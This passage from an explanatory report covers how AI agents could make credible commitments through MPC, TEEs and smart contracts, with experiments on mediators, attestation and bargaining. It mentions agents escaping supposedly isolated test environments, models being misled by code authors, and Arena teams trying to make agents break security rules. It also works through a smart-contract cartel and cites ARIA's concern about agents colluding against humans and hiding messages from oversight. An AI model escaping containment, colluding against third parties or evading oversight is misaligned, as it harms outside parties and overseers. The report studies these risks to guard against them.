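A model could also help when Ana isn't allowed to read the code. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model could inspect a company's private code as part of attestation and report whether it meets the user's requirements. They call this a soft guarantee, and it again depends on a model that the code's author may have learned to mislead.

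In 2026, frontier AI agents escaped test environments that their developers believed were isolated, so a secure box must guard against the programs inside it as well as the host. Ana's and Ben's models should therefore have no network access and only the tools they need, and separate ordinary code should release only outputs of the agreed form.

Ana and Ben can avoid many of these problems if the model finishes its work before they enter any secrets. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a model could write a circuit for the parts of a task that cryptography can handle. For the car, it could help Ana and Ben turn "a fair price, given the mileage and the repairs" into a short formula that both can read and test. MPC could then compute the price in seconds, and no sentence in Ben's document could change the formula. The two research groups can't do this, because no formula can determine whether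 their projects compete.

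## Commitments between AI systems: proposals and experiments

### A purchase between two companies

Suppose one company's purchasing agent wants to buy a machine part from another company's sales agent. The buyer would pay up to 100 dollars and the seller would accept 80, and neither wants the other to know its limit. The agents could combine a joint computation with a smart contract:

1. They agree on a short public program. If the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's, it sets the price at the midpoint. Otherwise it reports "no deal".
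2. The buyer pays 150 dollars into the contract and the seller pays in 30. The contract returns both sums if no result arrives by a deadline.
3. Each agent submits its limit, with a signature showing that it accepts the program and acts for its company.
4. An MPC protocol or a TEE checks the signatures, compares 100 with 80, sets the price at 90 and signs an order to the contract.
5. The contract returns 60 dollars to the buyer and holds the other 90. Once a courier confirms delivery, it pays the seller 90 and returns the 30. If no confirmation arrives in time, the buyer gets the 90 back and the seller's 30 as well.

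The rules require every buyer to deposit the same 150 dollars, because a buyer that deposited exactly its limit of 100 would reveal that limit before the computation started. The seller would lose its 30-dollar deposit by breaking the deal, so it has no reason to do so unless someone else offers more than 120 dollars for the part.

The companies could also let their agents negotiate in an ordinary logged chat, but they would then see much more:

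| | Released after a deal | Released after no deal |
|---|---|---|
| Logged chat | The price and every message, including any limits the agents mentioned | Every message |
| Joint computation | The price and the signed order | Only "no deal" |

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) makes a similar comparison for negotiations inside a TEE and describes the result of a failed negotiation as "Zero Revelation". That is nearly right for the purchase, where a buyer who entered 100 and gets "no deal" learns only that the seller's limit is above 100.

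As in the car sale, the midpoint rule lets each side work out the other's limit after a deal, and it gives both agents a reason to lie. Suppose both agents know that each limit is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 120 dollars. In one equilibrium, the buyer's agent enters about 91.70 instead of 100, and the seller's enters about 88.30 instead of 80. The price is still 90, but two companies miss their deal if the buyer's limit is above the seller's by less than 15 dollars.

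Once the computation has signed the order, neither company can stop the payment. But the contract still relies on the courier, and a confirmed delivery doesn't show that the part works. The companies would need an inspector or a court to determine that.

### Bargaining without an agreed rule

The two companies had already agreed to split the gain evenly. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) deals with agents that have no agreed rule for dividing gains. They might be dividing computing power, settling a lawsuit, or deciding what values to give an AI system they train together.

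In the model, each agent commits to a program that will bargain for it, and bargaining starts once each agent knows which program the other has chosen. The programs then state what they demand and what they will do if they can't agree, such as walking away or starting a conflict. Before bargaining starts, an agent can bind itself to limits on the program it will choose. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or spend the time preparing.

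A program can base its demand on what it can prove about the other program. One example demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. Two agents that both use this program can settle on half each, since neither would accept less.

Agents can also commit in stages. A developer could publish a specification that requires its agent to treat both sides alike, then let the agent choose an exact program once it knows more.

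This proposal is still theoretical. The model is qualitative and leaves most of its implications for later work. It assumes that every commitment is credible and that nobody has private information, whereas private information is the main subject of DiGiovanni and Clifton's work on conditional disclosure. But their theorem describes equilibria among players who commit simultaneously, and the newer model assumes neither simultaneous commitments nor an equilibrium. A full analysis of the purchase would have to combine the two approaches.

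### Testing agents where money is at stake

Sun and colleagues want researchers to test cooperating agents on public ledgers. Programs there already make commitments to each other, and people with a lot to gain try to exploit them. Laboratory studies often assume an honest central mediator, so they can't show what happens when the mediator or the users find a way to cheat.

Sun and colleagues expect several kinds of cheating. An agent might flood the network so that the mediator never receives the other agents' commitments. Some cooperative learning methods need proof of how an opponent trains, and a mediator that supplies this proof could steer agents towards the equilibrium it prefers. Agents that no longer trust the mediator might go back to guessing their opponents' behaviour from past moves and lose part of the gain from cooperating.

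Their 2023 paper calls for such tests but doesn't run any. At the time, cryptographic proofs that a neural network had run correctly worked for models about the size of GPT-2 and made them 10 to 20 times slower.

The largest current programme is *Scaling Trust*, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. It has nearly £50 million for tools and research that would let AI agents coordinate securely. The programme's director, Alex Obadia, co-founded Flashbots, the company where Sun worked on the ledger proposal.

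ARIA's programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), describes agents that make contracts with each other without an intermediary. A delivery van's agent might pay residents' agents a few pence for the fumes in their street, or a lender might prove that it had deleted a customer's financial history. ARIA considers protected hardware already usable when the stakes are low, and suggests cryptography for higher stakes if the computation is small or the parties can accept the overhead.

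Much of the testing will take place in an "Arena" where agents compete for prizes. Each agent gets a task and a set of security rules, and ARIA scores it on both. Some teams will enter only to make other agents break their rules. In the first version of the thesis, from November 2025, ARIA suggested a challenge in which agents with secret lists score by finding the entries their lists have in common, but lose if anyone learns more than that. It also suggested a negotiation in which hardware erases the shared data if the deal fails.

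That first version also listed commitment devices among the things ARIA did not expect to fund. The February 2026 version drops the list and invites research on when credible commitments provably make new outcomes possible. But it also removes game theory as a core research area, so the programme may do more for the security of protocols than for the incentives of those who use them.

ARIA offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million in its first call, which closed in March 2026, and has since announced its funded projects. It originally planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects it to open in early 2027. ARIA is building it with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. An initial specification is out, but there are no competition results yet.

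### How language models use a mediator

Even if an honest mediator were available, agents would have to recognise that using it was in their interest. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counted as two. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

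The models played five games and made more than 50,000 decisions. Four were social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if they cooperate. They included the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player game about paying into a common fund. The fifth, the stag hunt, served as a check, because cooperation is already an equilibrium in that game.

The researchers compared four ways of making cooperation worthwhile:

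- Repetition, where the same players meet again and remember recent rounds.
- Reputation, where partners change but a player can see its new partner's record.
- Mediation, where players may delegate their move to a mediator of the kind that Monderer and Tennenholtz describe.
- Contracts, where players agree on payments that depend on their actions.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the players voted for every design they approved of. They then played with the winning design, but could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

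In CoopEval's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If a contract makes a lone defector transfer 1.5 to the other player, both end up with 1.5. Each player then does better by cooperating, whether the other cooperates (2 instead of 1.5) or defects (1.5 instead of 1).

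The researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The scores below are averages over the four dilemmas. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.227 | Not calculated |
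| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o often cooperated, and it nearly vanished in the simulation because the others exploited it. With a mediator, GPT-4o scored only 0.243 because it often failed to delegate, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored over 0.85. In some cases GPT-4o identified one action as always best but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

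In the Prisoner's Dilemma and one other game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. One proposal with this property was often enough, because all the players could vote for it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, though the simpler form of reputation needs a weaker notion of equilibrium. The differences in the table therefore reflect how well the models used the mechanisms. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators may be easier to understand than a long record of past games. He also cautions that the ranking applies only to these implementations. A different voting rule, or a shared norm for judging reputations, could change the order.

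CoopEval assumes an honest mediator, though getting one is the hardest part of the problem. The mediator always follows its published rule, all payments go through, and the players know each other's payoffs. The experiment involves no cryptography, no protected hardware and no operator who might cheat. The score of 0.695 therefore measures only how well these models use an honest mediator.

### Can an agent tell that it is in a safe place?

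A language model does the same calculations on an ordinary server as in a TEE, so its only evidence about the computer it runs on is the text it receives. This matters for the secret negotiations that Stephenson and colleagues proposed, where the inventor's agent should reveal the idea only if the TEE is real.

Bottazzi and Park tested how ten models respond to evidence about security. Each model acted for an inventor and answered a question from an investor's agent. Each did five runs for every combination of ten inventions and four conditions, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much of the invention each answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

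| What the inventor's agent was given | Mean disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that it was not in a TEE | 0.303 |
| A statement that it was in a TEE | 0.445 |
| The same statement, and an attestation check that passed | 0.468 |
| The same statement, and an attestation check that failed | 0.091 |

The unsupported statement raised disclosure by 0.142, and a successful check added only 0.023. An investor who lied about the TEE would therefore get most of the benefit, at least from an average model.

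A successful check had a small effect on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Seven models revealed more, by about 0.18 on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640. But GPT-4o's score fell by 0.531, Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.569 to 0.163, and Kimi K2.5's fell slightly. All ten models revealed less when the check failed than when they had only the statement. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety.

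However, the attestation was simulated. The models ran on ordinary servers, and the checking tool simply returned "true" or "false". A model that stayed quiet after a successful check may have been suspicious for good reason, since no TEE protected it. Bottazzi and Park also assume that a model reveals more because it feels safer, which may not hold for every model. Repeating the test in a real TEE would be difficult because the TEE would hide the answers from the researchers too.

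A simple engineering solution to part of the problem is to have the inventor's own software check the attestation and give the model the secret only if the check passes. A false statement in the conversation then can't make the model reveal the secret, because the model doesn't have it. But this wouldn't help with models that become more guarded when they are safe.

Bottazzi and Park started this work after testing language models on Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. In one version, the models could negotiate in secret, with a promise that nothing would leak if they failed to reach a pact. The researchers expected more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones, sent fewer messages and played more selfishly.

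They suspect that the agents didn't trust the promised secrecy, but they report no figures for this test, and other explanations are possible. The models may have found the procedure confusing. Also, alliances in ordinary Diplomacy aren't binding, so secrecy alone gives a player no reason to keep one.

### Agreements against outsiders

Suppose two suppliers can each make a part for 80 dollars, and a buyer wants ten parts and would pay up to 100 dollars for each. If the suppliers compete, the price falls to about 80 dollars. If both ask for 100 dollars and split the order, each makes a profit of 20 dollars on five parts, or 100 dollars in total. But either could instead ask for 99 dollars, sell all ten parts and earn 190 dollars.

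The temptation to undercut makes cartels unstable, and their members can't ask a court to enforce an illegal agreement. A smart contract could enforce it for them. If each supplier had to forfeit 100 dollars for asking less than 100 dollars per part, undercutting would earn only 90 dollars. The buyer would then pay 1,000 dollars instead of about 800.

The buyer couldn't easily bribe a supplier to leave the cartel either. A supplier who left would lose the 100-dollar deposit, so it would have to earn more than 200 dollars on the order to come out ahead. The buyer would therefore have to pay over 100 dollars per part, more than the cartel charges.

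This cartel would score 1 on CoopEval's scale, because the scale counts only the players' own payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use cooperation mechanisms to collude at the expense of others, and recommend caution in applying their results. ARIA worries that agents who learn cryptography might "collude and cartelise against humans", and lists hiding messages from oversight among the new abilities that agents could use.

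One reply is that enforcement can leave evidence. On a public ledger, a competition authority could see that a contract punishes low prices. Privacy is also compatible with oversight to some extent. In the purchase, only the two limits are secret, so an auditor can read the program and confirm that it contains no minimum price. A regulator could require companies in certain markets to use only published programs.

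This would stop careless or law-abiding companies, but a determined cartel could run its agreement elsewhere. If the suppliers kept the rule inside a TEE or an MPC protocol, outsiders would see only that both charged the same price.

ARIA plans an oversight board with members from universities, industry and civil society, but the board would rule on changes to the Arena's challenges, not police markets. Tewolde and his colleagues are studying whether a mechanism can support useful cooperation without helping agents collude against third parties. Until there is a good answer, it seems safer to use these tools where the people affected by a deal are also parties to it.

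### Threats and hard-line demands

Commitments can also hurt the parties themselves. The purchase creates a gain of 20 dollars to divide. Suppose both agents know this, and each can bind itself in advance either to demand 15 dollars or to accept whatever is left. If neither demands 15, they split the gain evenly. If only one does, the other gets 5. If both do, there is no deal.

This is a game of chicken. In the equilibrium where both agents behave the same way, each makes the hard demand half the time, so a quarter of the deals fail. Each agent averages $7.50 instead of the $10 it would get from an even split.

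When a purchase fails, the parties lose only the gain from trade. In an armed dispute, an agent might commit to attack unless the other side gives in, and if both sides do this, the result could be disastrous. Better commitment technology makes these threats more credible and also makes peaceful agreements possible.

Agents have several defences against each other's demands, but each has a weakness. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that an agent might block information about the other's demands. The other agent then has less reason to make demands, because they can't influence the first. But if both agents do this and then commit to high demands, each learns of the other's commitment too late to change its own.

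Agents could also make clashes less damaging. A reader's comment on the model describes two agents that each insist on 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. If they take 50% each, both lose one point for taking too much. Each then loses another 2 points because the other ends up 4 points short of 51%, so both keep 47% instead of losing everything.

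The model's author considers safe Pareto improvements, such as the agreement in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's seaway dispute, among the most promising ways to reduce conflict between AI systems. But the agents have to adopt such an agreement before they clash, and making clashes less damaging can encourage agents to make tougher demands.

The operator of a shared bargaining service could refuse programs that contain threats. This would keep the service from making threats more credible, although agents could still commit to them elsewhere.

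### Who sets the rules and chooses the deal

Even for a simple purchase, the companies must agree on a program, a deadline, a way to prove who each agent acts for, and a courier whose confirmation they both recognize. If they use a TEE, they must also agree on which chips to accept. Negotiating these terms for a single part would probably cost more than the 20 dollars they stand to gain, so this kind of trade needs common standards.

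ARIA hopes that shared protocols will let agents deal with each other directly, instead of through a platform that sets the rules and charges fees. But someone has to write the protocols, and ARIA's open questions include who should decide on system-wide rules and how. A standard would work only if the agents' developers, the chip makers and the companies that use the agents all accepted it. Outsiders who may be harmed, such as a buyer facing a cartel, have no say in the standard unless a regulator gives them one.

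Tewolde proposes a "mechanism card", based on the documents that AI companies publish about their models. It would list what a mechanism needs to work, what its designers have proved about it, how it performed in tests, and what safety failures occurred. A card for the purchase could include warnings that both companies must trust the courier and that the midpoint rule rewards lying.

Even with a common standard for running programs, the agents would still have to agree on which program to run. Any price between 80 and 100 dollars leaves both companies better off, and different rules for choosing one can seem equally fair. Suppose the buyer has spent 6 dollars on inspecting the part. Its agent wants to split this cost by taking 3 dollars off the midpoint of 90, for a price of 87. The seller's agent sees the inspection as the buyer's own expense and insists on 90. If each submits its own program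 and neither gives way, there is no deal.

The agents could agree that if both insist, the computation will choose between their two prices by a coin toss with probability 0.8, and otherwise report no deal. If both insist, the buyer then gains 0.8 × 11.50 = 9.20 dollars on average and the seller 0.8 × 8.50 = 6.80. By giving way, the buyer would gain 10 and the seller 7, so each still does slightly better by giving way if it expects the other to insist. But both have more reason to insist than if a clash always meant no deal.

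Voting worked fairly well in CoopEval. In most cases, at least one proposed mediator or contract won every player's approval 70–90% of the time. One of the two exceptions was contracts in the trust game, where the two players have different roles. But most of the games put all players in the same position, which makes an equal outcome an obvious choice. Contracts could also divide the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138 under contracts, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.557.

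In a dispute over price, each company's agent might vote only for its own proposal. CoopEval breaks such ties at random, which would encourage each agent to propose the most one-sided deal that the other would still sign.

A standard could therefore include a default rule, such as setting the price at the midpoint, which agents use unless both choose another. Most companies would then avoid an argument, but whoever wrote the default would influence how buyers and sellers divided the gains from every such sale. If the standard instead set the price at the seller's limit, the same part would cost 80 dollars, and the seller would have a strong reason to overstate its limit.
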